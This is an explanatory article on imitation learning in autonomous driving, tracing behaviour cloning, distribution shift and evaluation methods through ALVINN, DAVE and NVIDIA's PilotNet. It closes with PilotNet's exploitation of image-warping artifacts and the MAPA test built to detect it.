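# Imitation learning in autonomous driving, from ALVINN to end-to-end systems

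## What it means to learn driving from human drivers

Imitation learning in autonomous driving trains a computer to drive by having it copy recordings of people driving. Engineers fit a car with cameras and sometimes other sensors, and log the sensor data together with what the driver does with the wheel and pedals at the same moments. They then adjust a neural network until it produces roughly the driver's actions from the sensor data. Dean Pomerleau did this in 1988 with ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a test vehicle. Three decades later, imitation was still the dominant way to train a network to handle the whole driving task, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

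### The modular stack and the single policy

Engineers divide driving into four tasks. These are sensing the car's surroundings (lanes, signals, other road users), predicting what other road users will do next, planning the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and controlling the steering, throttle and brake to follow that plan. A modular stack uses separate software for each task and passes data between the modules in fixed formats. The thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) says the vast majority of autonomous driving companies use this approach, and describes their planners as hand-coded rules. The stacks can be large. Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, ran on about thirty modules in six layers.

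In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a much smaller stack for an experiment, with no prediction step. One network, trained on 2,500 labelled images, classifies every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static object. A second network, trained on 500 images, estimates whether the car is at an intersection. The planner is a hand-written program with five states: follow the road, turn left, turn right, go straight through an intersection, and stop for a hazard. While following the road, it places waypoints at a fixed distance from the right-hand edge. When the summed probability of an obstacle passes a threshold, it switches to the hazard state and requests an emergency stop. A PID controller (a standard feedback rule that corrects for the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change) turns the waypoints into steering,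 throttle and brake, aiming for 20 km/h.

Engineers can usually trace a mistake in a modular driving system to one module, which is a large part of the design's appeal. Researchers have long disagreed about the drawbacks of dividing the system this way, and they still do.

The alternative is to fit a single policy to recorded driving. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that turns what the car senses into a driving action or a planned path. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that turns raw sensor data into a plan or control actions. Because the program is differentiable, training can use an error in the final plan to correct every part of the program, back to the first layer that handles pixels. The definition allows intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected cars, as long as training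 adjusts all the parts together. Tampuu and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions.

Working systems can be hard to classify as modular or end-to-end. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the robotaxi company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models but kept a separate layer that checks every path those models generate.

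### The behavior cloning objective

The plainest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which treats driving as ordinary supervised learning: here is an input, here is the right answer, adjust the network until its answers match. Written out, training looks for

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

The index i runs over the recorded moments, perhaps millions. The observation oᵢ is the sensor data at moment i, such as a camera image and the current speed. The action aᵢ is what the human did at that moment, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The policy π is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and π_θ(oᵢ) is the action it gives for observation oᵢ. The loss ℓ measures how much the network's action differs from the human's, and is zero when they are identical. The best θ is the one that minimizes the sum of the losses over the whole recording.

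Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, used a typical loss, the squared difference in steering plus a constant times the squared difference in acceleration. The constant sets how much a pedal error counts relative to a steering error. Because the differences are squared, one steering error of 4 degrees adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of 1 degree. For each batch of 120 recorded moments, their training program computed the loss and changed the weights slightly to reduce it.

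The formula has no term for collisions, lanes or traffic law, so the policy learns about them only as far as matching a human driver requires. The method therefore depends heavily on the recordings. According to Codevilla and colleagues, it works only if the demonstrator is good at the task and the observation contains enough information to determine the demonstrator's action. The second condition fails at an intersection, where the camera image is the same whether the driver means to turn left or go straight.

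Most recorded driving consists of going straight at a steady speed. A policy can therefore reach a low total training error by copying these easy moments very precisely, even if it does badly on the few hard ones.

### Why copy people at all

Demonstrations of driving are unusually plentiful because people drive every day, and a car that logs its sensors and controls produces training data with no extra effort from the driver. Codevilla and colleagues see this as the main attraction of imitation learning. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead describe expert demonstrations as costly to collect, often noisy, and sometimes examples of driving that nobody should copy. Both views can be right, because good driving in rare and difficult situations is harder to collect than ordinary driving.

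The correct action is also hard to write down. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street a child may be running after it, so the car should slow down. On a highway hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may well be safer. In a modular stack, the perception team must decide to detect balls, and the behaviour team must give them a different cost in each setting. Roadworks, accidents ahead and other drivers' mistakes all need the same treatment, and the list has no obvious end. Human drivers mostly handle such situations without being able to state the rule they followed, but a recording still captures what they did.

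One could also let the car find out for itself. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error: the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. In the CARLA experiment the reward had five terms, a positive one each for speed and for distance covered towards the goal, and a negative one each for collision damage, for overlapping the sidewalk and for overlapping the opposite lane. Nobody has to demonstrate anything. But the policy has to hit things in order to learn that hitting things is bad, and it needs a great deal of practice. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their reinforcement learner about 12 days of simulated driving and their imitation learner about 14 hours of human recordings, and the imitation learner did better on every task. (By the standards of reinforcement learning, 12 days was a short run.)

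Danger alone rules out most trial-and-error practice on real roads, and Chen and colleagues found that almost all research on reinforcement learning for driving had stayed in simulation. In one exception, the British company Wayve trained a car in 2019 to follow a lane on quiet countryside roads. Chen and colleagues note that imitation learning had managed a similar task three decades earlier.

### Distribution shift

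Behavior cloning treats each recorded moment as a separate training example, but on the road each action the policy takes affects what the camera shows next. A policy trained on careful human driving therefore gets familiar camera views only while it drives much as the human did. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training recordings and those the policy encounters when it drives.

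A small heading error can quickly take a car into situations missing from its training data. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) down the middle of a straight lane, with its heading off by a constant 1 degree. In 5 seconds it covers 100 metres, and because the sine of 1 degree is about 0.0175, it drifts about 1.75 metres to one side. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, it starts with 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it touches the line after about 2.4 seconds. After 5 seconds, half of it is in the next lane. The camera now shows the road from a position and angle that no careful driver recorded, and the training data contain no example of how to get back, so the next action is likely to be worse than the last one.

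*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how mistakes compound in behavior cloning. A policy that makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited would make about Tε mistakes over T steps if no mistake affected later steps. For behavior cloning, the guarantee is only that the expected number stays within T²ε. Roughly, the extra factor of T arises because a first mistake at any step can leave the policy in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. At ten decisions per second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the first formula gives 0.06 mistakes per minute, while the second allows up to 36. A policy will often still respond sensibly when the car is slightly displaced, but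 Ross and colleagues note that some problems do reach the bound.

Recording more of the same kind of driving does not always improve the learner. Ross and colleagues trained a controller on a person's laps in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Adding more laps did not improve its driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering from a mistake. Their solution, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner drive and has an expert label the states it visits with the correct action. The learner then trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

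### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and CARLA

A test's ability to detect distribution shift depends on whether the policy's output moves the car. In an open-loop test it doesn't: the policy is fed a recording, and each output is compared with what the human did. This is cheap and safe, but it can completely miss the drift in the example above. An error of 1 degree looks small, and the next image comes from the human's car, which is still in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, so its errors affect the images it receives next.

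Waymo uses "open-loop" a little more broadly, for any simulation that replays recorded traffic, and compares it to stepping into a video. The surrounding cars move, but they don't react to the tested car. If it brakes to avoid someone cutting in, the car behind carries on as recorded.

Much of the closed-loop research takes place in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on a commercial game engine and released in 2017. A driving program receives simulated camera images and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator moves the car, the other traffic and the pedestrians, and logs collisions and departures from the lane. The first version had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing, and 18 combinations of weather and light. CARLA has since grown and remains a standard platform. *A Graph-based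 Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, used six of its towns.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Some results from public roads come from cars with a person at the wheel who must step in when the software errs, and others come from cars without such a person. The usual terms for this distinction come from the engineering standards body SAE, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels according to who performs the driving task. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, gives an example of each level.

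| Level | SAE's name | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help in steering or speed | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, with help in both | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, until it asks the person to take over | Traffic jam chauffeur |
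| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, everywhere | Same as level 4, in all conditions |

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the person is driving even with hands and feet off the controls, and must supervise constantly. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. It describes the intended division of labour and indicates little about skill. In SAE's terms, a person who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

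Tesla and Waymo are the standard examples of the two arrangements. Tesla trains its Full Self-Driving software on data from customers' cars. The drivers of those cars remain legally responsible for them, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo runs taxis with no human driver, and its service covered 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

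A mile driven under human supervision is weaker evidence of the software's safety than an unsupervised mile, because the supervisor may have prevented a crash the software was about to cause. The rules for reporting crashes also differ. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report a level 3 to 5 crash if it causes enough property damage. They have to report a level 2 crash only if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or the vehicle struck a pedestrian or another unprotected road user.

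### The main systems by year

Work on imitation learning in autonomous driving includes ALVINN (1988), DAVE (2005) and DAVE-2, also known as PilotNet (2016). Conditional imitation learning followed in 2017, ChauffeurNet in 2018, Learning by Cheating in 2019 and Wayve's urban driving policy in 2020. TransFuser and Roach appeared in 2021, InterFuser in 2022, UniAD in 2023 and Tesla FSD v12 in 2024. DiffusionDrive, ORION and AutoVLA followed in 2025, and RS2E in 2026.

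## ALVINN, a network trained by watching a driver

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon University had equipped with cameras, a laser range finder and several computers. Dean Pomerleau built the first version in 1988 and kept developing the system into the 1990s. The 1988 version learned from artificial pictures of roads, and a program computed the correct steering for each picture, so the network did not yet imitate a driver. By 1990, a person driving the van supplied the correct steering instead.

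### The 1988 version

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with three layers of units, each holding a number called its activation. Input units get their activations from the sensors, and each later unit computes its own from a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. The input layer had 960 units for a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and 256 for a range finder image of 8 by 32. One more input unit indicated whether the road in the previous image had been lighter or darker than its surroundings, a value the network could have copied to its output. The middle layer had 29 hidden units, and the output layer had 45 steering units running from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed the curve represented by the most active steering unit.

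A program drew 1,200 training pictures of roads in varying positions and light. Because the program had placed each road, it could also compute the correct steering curve, the one that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network came within two outputs of the correct one on about 90% of new artificial pictures. It then drove the real van along 400 metres of path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second.

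That is slower than walking pace, and a hand-written vision program from the same university drove the course twice as fast. But that program took many months to develop and tune, whereas the network trained in half an hour once the picture generator existed. The range finder mattered little for following a road. The driving did not get noticeably worse when Pomerleau fed the network a constant range image with no obstacles in it.

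The artificial pictures were the weak point. They took about six hours of computer time to generate, and if their roads curved less than the real one, the network failed at sharp bends. Pomerleau also concluded that a generator for multi-lane roads would be too complex to be practical.

### Training on the fly

In 1990, Pomerleau introduced training "on the fly" in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network used behavior cloning to learn from a person as they drove the van.

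By then the network had shrunk to 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, with about 5,000 weights. Pomerleau expected distribution shift to be a problem, because a competent driver never shows the network how to get back to the middle of the road. He also expected that training on a long straight stretch would erase what the network had learned about curves. He considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but learning would have had to be switched off during each swerve away from the centre and on again for the return, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

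The solution was to make the missing images in software. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, set out the 1991 procedure, which repeats this cycle:

1. The computer takes one camera image, reduces it to 30 by 32 pixels and notes the driver's steering direction.
2. It shifts the image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appears to be up to 1.75 metres from its true position. Pixels near the bottom show nearby ground and therefore move further than pixels near the top.
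3. It corrects the steering direction for each of the 14 shifted images.
4. The original and the 14 copies replace 15 of the 200 examples in a buffer. Ten of the discarded examples are those on which the network makes the smallest error, and the computer picks the other five at random.
5. The training program goes once through all 200 examples, adjusts the weights, and starts again with a new image.

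ALVINN learned to follow a road in about 50 training cycles, using around 50 camera images and 700 altered copies. Training took five minutes on a workstation of the time, while the driver covered roughly 540 metres at 4 mph. The network could then process 25 images per second and drive the van at its top speed of 20 mph (32 km/h).

Discarding the easiest examples keeps the buffer from filling with examples of straight road. But this rule alone would preserve the driver's mistakes. If the driver gets distracted and briefly steers the wrong way, the network would keep making a large error on that example, and the example would stay in the buffer until the network had learned to copy the mistake. The five random replacements eventually remove such examples.

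The corrected steering comes from a simple model of how people drive. It assumes that the driver is heading for a point on the road some distance ahead, and that a displaced van should head for the same point. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, a doctoral thesis, gives the radius r of the required turn as

r = (l² + d²) / 2d

Here l is the distance to the point ahead, and d is how far to the side of that point the van would end up if it drove straight. Suppose the driver is going straight, the point is 7 metres ahead, and the software shifts the image to show the view from 0.5 metres further right. Then r = (49 + 0.25) / 1, or about 49 metres, and the label for the shifted image is a left turn of that radius. Pomerleau found that a point two to three seconds ahead gave stable steering between 5 and 55 mph.

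Shifting an image also leaves a gap at one side, where the camera saw nothing. Pomerleau at first filled the gap with the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. Both the length of the smear and the correct steering depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove poorly because real images contain no smear. Filling the gap by extending the lines parallel to the van's heading cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

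In his thesis, Pomerleau also measured how much the altered images and the buffer contributed. Three networks trained on 150 metres of bicycle path that ended in a long right-hand bend, and then each drove a different 100 metres at 4 mph. Without altered images or a buffer, the van soon ran off the right side of the path. With altered images alone, it stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 cm to the right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. With both, the average offset was 2.7 cm and the standard deviation 14.8 cm. The experiment supports the worry about distribution shift but does not isolate its effect, because Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to the bend at the end of training, and altered images also help with that problem by adding variety.

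To get these figures, Pomerleau ran a tube from a bucket of water to the van's rear axle and measured the trail of drips against marks along the centre of the path. In another test, over 140 metres at 5 mph, the van averaged 6.9 cm from the centre when the network steered and 5.7 cm when its human trainer did.

### Spreading the answer over several outputs

The obvious way to use 30 steering outputs is to ask for an activation of 1 at the correct output and 0 everywhere else. ALVINN's target was instead a hill of activation centred on the correct direction. In the 1991 version, the target for each output was

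x = e^(−d²/10)

where d is now the distance, counted in outputs, from the correct direction. If that direction lies halfway between two outputs, both are at distance 0.5 and have a target of 0.98. Moving outwards on either side, the targets are 0.80, 0.54, 0.29, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.01. To steer, the computer found the most active output and took the centre of mass of the hill around it, which allowed directions between two outputs.

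A hill is easier to learn because similar road images then have similar targets. Suppose the road moves a few pixels to the right in the image, enough to move the correct direction by one output. With a single active output, one target changes from 1 to 0 and its neighbour from 0 to 1, whereas with the hill no target changes by more than about 0.26.

Pomerleau compared the codes on 66 images from another stretch of the training road, averaging over four networks for each code. Networks with a single active output made 34% more steering error than those with the hill and took twice as long to train. A third design had only one output, whose activation gave the steering angle directly, and its error was 59% higher than the hill's. With only one number to set, its hidden units all learned to detect the same thing, whether the road was on the left or the right. Such a network also cannot represent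 two alternative directions at once, so if some features of the image indicate a sharp left and others a sharp right, the two cancel out and the van goes straight.

### What the hidden units detected

ALVINN's hidden units learned to detect different features depending on the training roads, without any programmed description of what a road looks like. On roads of a fixed width, a typical unit responded to a road-shaped region at one to three positions in the image. One such unit became active when the road was far to the left, and pushed the outputs towards a sharp left turn. When the width varied, units detected a single edge of the road instead. On multi-lane highways, they detected the painted lines.

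Because the network learned for itself which image features to use, it could also rely on features that only happened to accompany correct steering. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had relied mostly on the ditch, which was now on the left.

On a highway, one network learned to steer by the patch of grass beside the road, whose size in the image showed how far left the van was. On 32 test images in which a guardrail hid the grass, the network's steering error was more than double its average over all 180 test images. Pomerleau argued that a longer training drive would not necessarily have fixed this, because the grass is a good guide for many miles and the few exceptions add little to the total error.

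Pomerleau addressed this by altering the training images. Each time an image was used for training, the software had a three in four chance of changing one patch of it, either by changing the brightness of an existing feature or by adding a new one. Most patches were near the upper corners, where barriers and passing cars tend to appear. The network then learned to rely mainly on the line at the left edge of its lane. Adding random noise to every pixel, a more common technique, made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass visible.

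### Highway driving and Dickmanns's system

Training with the altered patches let the network drive much farther. A network trained without them on two miles of four-lane highway drove about four miles before it swerved at a bridge with concrete barriers. With the patches included in training, the longest run on the same highway was 21.2 miles (34 km), and two others were slightly over 10 miles. The vehicle was the Navlab II, a more rugged successor to the van. It averaged 45 mph on the longest run and could reach 55 mph. It kept to the left lane to avoid exit ramps, and 14 cars passed it without disturbing the steering. The run ended when the width of the road changed and the safety driver had to step in.

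Two years later Pomerleau (1994), in *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System*, reported that ALVINN had steered military Humvees as fast as 70 mph, and that its longest drives without a person taking over had exceeded 90 miles. Time's *On the Road with ALVINN* describes a less successful drive, in which a Humvee at 88 km/h veered right across the highway and then left onto the gravel shoulder before the graduate student Todd Jochem took the wheel.

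The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had meanwhile built a fast system for highway driving. Its programmers chose the features to track, such as painted lines, and designed special hardware and software to track them. According to Pomerleau, it could drive at up to 60 mph on the autobahn when ALVINN's van could not exceed 20. Its distance record before ALVINN's was 12 miles, on a newly paved and painted stretch closed to other traffic.

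Pomerleau argued that learning made a driving system more flexible. To adapt a hand-designed system to a new kind of road, engineers have to decide which features matter, write detectors for them, and work out how to steer from their positions. ALVINN needed only a few minutes of watching someone drive there. That difference is real, and ALVINN did handle a wide range of roads, but the distance records are weaker evidence because the roads and traffic were different and the account of both systems comes from Pomerleau, who built ALVINN. He acknowledged in 1992 that a numerical comparison was impossible because no other group had carefully measured how accurately its system drove.

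### Separate networks, intersections and forks

ALVINN adapted to different roads through retraining. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a highway, because small specialised networks learned faster and drove better than one network for all roads. A network trained without snow could not drive in snow, where the road looks darker than its surroundings instead of lighter.

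The system then needed a way to choose between the networks. In one early arrangement, one network followed the road using camera input, and another detected obstacles using range finder input. A hand-written rule gave control to the road follower unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn. Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe (1991), in *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance*, also used hand-written rules to select among networks, because they considered goal-directed driving difficult to achieve with networks alone. Using a map, the van drove half a mile on suburban streets, passed through three intersections and stopped at a planned destination.

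The networks controlled only the steering. In 1992 Pomerleau still considered controlling speed as well to be a long-term goal. A single network also couldn't handle intersections, and many early runs ended at one. At a fork, the 1988 network could produce two peaks of activation, one for each branch. The van followed the higher peak, and as the peaks changed from one image to the next, the steering often swung back and forth between the branches. *Life in the Fast Lane* (Jochem and Pomerleau, 1996) reported that the system could by then change lanes and get through intersections.

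## From DAVE to PilotNet: steering from camera images with deep networks

In ALVINN, every hidden unit had a separate weight for every pixel, so larger images would have required many more weights and more training examples. Convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had developed for reading handwriting, avoid much of that increase. In 2003 LeCun, by then at New York University, and the small company Net-Scale Technologies used a convolutional network to drive a model truck called DAVE. Two of the engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, later joined the chip maker NVIDIA and began developing the system now known as PilotNet.

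### What convolution changed

A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, such as 3 by 3 pixels. Neighbouring units cover neighbouring patches, and all of them use the same weights. Their outputs form a feature map, which shows where in the image one pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. A layer usually has several feature maps, each with its own weights, and later layers combine these patterns into larger ones.

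Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) illustrates weight sharing with an image of 14 by 14 pixels. A 3 by 3 patch fits in 12 by 12 positions, so there are 144 units with 9 connections each, or 1,296 connections. The units share their weights, so there are only 9 to learn. If each unit had its own weight for each of the 196 pixels, there would be 28,224. With fewer weights, the network can learn from fewer examples, and sharing them lets it recognize a pattern learned in one part of the image in the other parts too.

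### DAVE, a model truck among obstacles

DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle) was a proof of concept for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The vehicle was a radio-controlled truck 50 cm long, with two cameras mounted 11 cm apart. It sent video to a PC, which sent steering commands back. It had to drive over open ground at about 2 metres per second, going straight until it neared an obstacle and then steering around it.

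A person wearing video goggles collected the training data by driving the truck with a joystick through parks, backyards and construction sites. As LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, the driver had to go straight whenever no obstacle was near and turn at about the same distance from every obstacle. Inconsistent driving would have given the network conflicting answers for similar images. The recordings provided 95,000 pairs of images for training and 32,000 for testing.

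Each pair of images contained 51,852 numbers (149 by 58 pixels in three colour channels from two cameras). Connecting all of them to five hidden units, as in ALVINN, would have taken about 259,000 weights. DAVE's six-layer network had 3.15 million connections but about 72,000 weights. It used one pair of images at a time, because a network that saw several frames could have copied the truck's current rate of turn.

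On 35.8% of the test frames, the network's steering fell into a different class (left, straight or right) from the human's, but this error rate is a poor measure of driving. If a tree stands straight ahead and the human passed it on the left, a network that passes it on the right is marked wrong on every frame of the turn, even though the truck misses the tree. If the network makes the same turn as the human half a second later, about seven frames count as errors. The error rate can also understate serious mistakes, since a wrong turn just before a wall adds only a few errors to the total.

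LeCun and colleagues considered test drives the best measure of DAVE's performance and published videos of them. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues later reported in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that DAVE averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex environments, or ten seconds of driving at 2 metres per second.

Net-Scale Technologies also tried to find out what limited the network's accuracy. Training it on newer recordings, with more reliable video and a more practised driver, raised the share of test frames classified correctly from 42% to 64%. The newer test frames were probably cleaner too, so better training data may not explain the whole gain. Feeding the network one camera's image twice, instead of images from both cameras, lowered accuracy only from 64.2% to 62.8%.

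In a third experiment, the network drove and a person took over only when it was clearly heading for an obstacle. After retraining on these recordings, the network drove straight ahead and almost never avoided obstacles. According to the engineers, the person's steering had differed from the network's only during the rare corrections, so most of the new examples taught the network to go straight. Training mainly on the corrections helped, but the truck still drove worse than it had after plain behavior cloning.

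### DAVE-2 on public roads

NVIDIA's first version, DAVE-2, steered an ordinary car on public roads in 2016. The car's standard adaptive cruise control handled the speed, according to a reply under NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*.

The network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 250,000 weights. By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, in all kinds of weather and light. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, sampled them at ten per second, and included a higher proportion of curves so that straight driving would not dominate.

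The network's output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A radius describes a turn independently of the car, unlike a steering wheel angle, which turns different cars by different amounts. The radius becomes infinite when the car goes straight, but its inverse is 0 there and changes smoothly to 0.01 for a right-hand bend of 100 metres' radius or −0.01 for a left-hand one.

Like ALVINN, DAVE-2 needed training images that showed the road as if the car had drifted, so that it could learn to get back to the middle of the lane. Two extra cameras, on either side of the main one, supplied real off-centre views. Software simulated other sideways shifts and turns by warping the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. The label for each altered view was the steering that would return the car to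 its proper position and heading in two seconds. The software chose the size of the shifts and rotations at random, with twice the standard deviation that the team had measured in human drivers.

Before NVIDIA had a suitable car, the team tested the method with a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained only with shifted views drifted off the path after a few tens of metres. It could correct a sideways error but not a heading error, which soon produces a new sideways error. Adding rotated views solved the problem.

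### What 98% autonomy means

The team tested DAVE-2 first in a simulator made from about three hours of recorded video, covering 100 miles. The simulator warps each frame to show the view from wherever the network's steering would have taken the car. If the simulated car gets more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. The score is

autonomy = (1 − 6n/T) × 100%

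where n is the number of interventions and T is the length of the test in seconds. The 6 is the assumed time, in seconds, for a person to take over, re-centre the car and restart the system. For a score of 98%, 6n/T must equal 0.02, so T/n is 300 seconds, or one intervention every five minutes. At the test routes' average speed of about 33 mph, the car would travel less than three miles between interventions. A score that sounds nearly perfect therefore describes a car that needs rescuing twelve times an hour.

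The road test also gave a figure of about 98%, on a drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands in New Jersey, but this was the share of time the car actually steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. We can't work out from it how often the person took over, because real interventions need not last six seconds. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without an intervention.

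### Checking what the network used

ALVINN had sometimes steered by a ditch or a patch of grass, and a larger network could make the same kind of mistake. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of the image that controlled PilotNet's steering. They averaged the feature maps in each layer. Starting from the top layer, they enlarged the average to the size of the layer below, multiplied it by that layer's average, and repeated this down to the original image. The method picked out lane lines, the lower parts of parked cars and the grass at the edge of the road.

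To check the method, the team moved these regions sideways in 200 images and left the rest in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. This is good evidence that the selected regions affected the steering, but the team had widened them by 30 pixels, so the test can't show exactly which object was responsible.

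It also can't show that the network will cope with new surroundings. For a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team trained PilotNet on recordings of the course made during an unusually rainy spell. PilotNet drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. Retraining on the new conditions fixed both problems in time for the show.

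### From a steering angle to a trajectory

By 2020 PilotNet's output was a trajectory, described in training by 100 three-dimensional points one metre apart. A separate controller steered the car along it. A car's path depends on its build and the road's surface and sideways slope, as well as the steering angle. A controller can correct for these effects if it knows the intended path. A trajectory also shows where the car is about to go, and engineers can more easily combine it with a map or a separate obstacle detector.

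The network produced seven trajectories at once: staying in the lane, the first and second halves of a lane change in each direction, and taking the left or right branch where the road splits. An external navigation system chose among them. The early network could not start a turn, so a person had to take over at intersections.

The team still tested new versions by replaying real video in closed loop, now in an improved simulator, the Augmented Resimulator. The simulator counted a failure whenever a wheel touched the edge of the lane. The original input images were so coarse that the full moon would have been two pixels wide, and PilotNet sometimes swerved before an exit ramp. The team then used more pixels for the distant part of the road and kept the nearby part as it was. This raised the average distance between failures in the simulator by about 50% and required 70% more computation.

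Early PilotNet could steer an average of about 10 km on the Garden State Parkway before a person had to take over. By mid-2020, Bojarski and colleagues put the highway average at about 500 km, but their chart of the improvement over time comes from the resimulator. The main road evidence is a trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, with one highway intervention. The team left out places where highways split or merge. One intervention in 1,300 km is consistent with an average of 500 km, but also with many other averages, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 230 km to more than 50,000 km.

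### How distorted images gave the answer away

Until mid-2019, PilotNet's performance in the resimulator and on the road had improved together. Then, as the team added training data and adjusted the network, its resimulator results kept improving but the car became less stable on the road.

Some recordings of lane changes accidentally got into the resimulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly along with the human driver, although a network following the lane should have stayed in it. This was the first clue that the networks were getting the driver's path from something else in the images.

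The networks were getting the training label, which was the path back to where the human had driven, from the warping. The software assumed that the ground was flat and that nothing stood on it, so it distorted utility poles and other upright objects when it moved the viewpoint sideways. The distortion and the label both depended on the size and direction of that shift, so a network could learn to work out the label from a leaning pole without using the road. Pomerleau had met a cruder version of this problem when ALVINN learned to steer by the smears at the edge of its shifted images.

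The resimulator warped its images in the same way, so the shortcut worked there too. The network steered to reduce the distortion, which brought the simulated car back to the human's path. Since the human had mostly stayed in the lane, the network got a high score. On a real road, the camera image has no such distortion even when the car is drifting out of its lane, so a network that relies on the distortion will respond as if the car were already on the right path.

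Removing the poles would not have been enough, because the team found the same effect in artificial images of completely flat ground. There, the networks apparently used pixel differences too subtle for people to see. The engineers had also unknowingly made the problem worse by repeatedly keeping the changes that raised the resimulator score, which selected networks that exploited the distortion.

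They then built a test for it. A person drove the same stretch of highway twice, first near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge, and the network drove in a resimulation of each recording. A network that follows the road should take the same position in the lane both times. The score is

MAPA = ½ × |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%

MAPA stands for "model affinity to perturbation artifacts". The human's average distance from the lane centre is h_L in the left-hand recording and h_R in the right-hand one, with left counted as positive. The network's corresponding distances are y_L and y_R, and ȳ is their average. Suppose the human drove 0.5 metres left of the centre and then 0.5 metres right of it, while the network averaged 0.4 metres left and 0.2 metres right. Then ȳ is 0.1, both fractions are 0.6, and the score is 60%. A network that kept 0.2 metres to the left both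 times would score 0%, because subtracting ȳ removes any constant bias. Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50%.

### Replacing the driver's path with the lane centre

The team solved the problem by changing the labels. People marked the edges of the lane in the recordings, and PilotNet had to predict the path halfway between them. Networks trained this way scored below 5% on the MAPA test and drove very well on the road.

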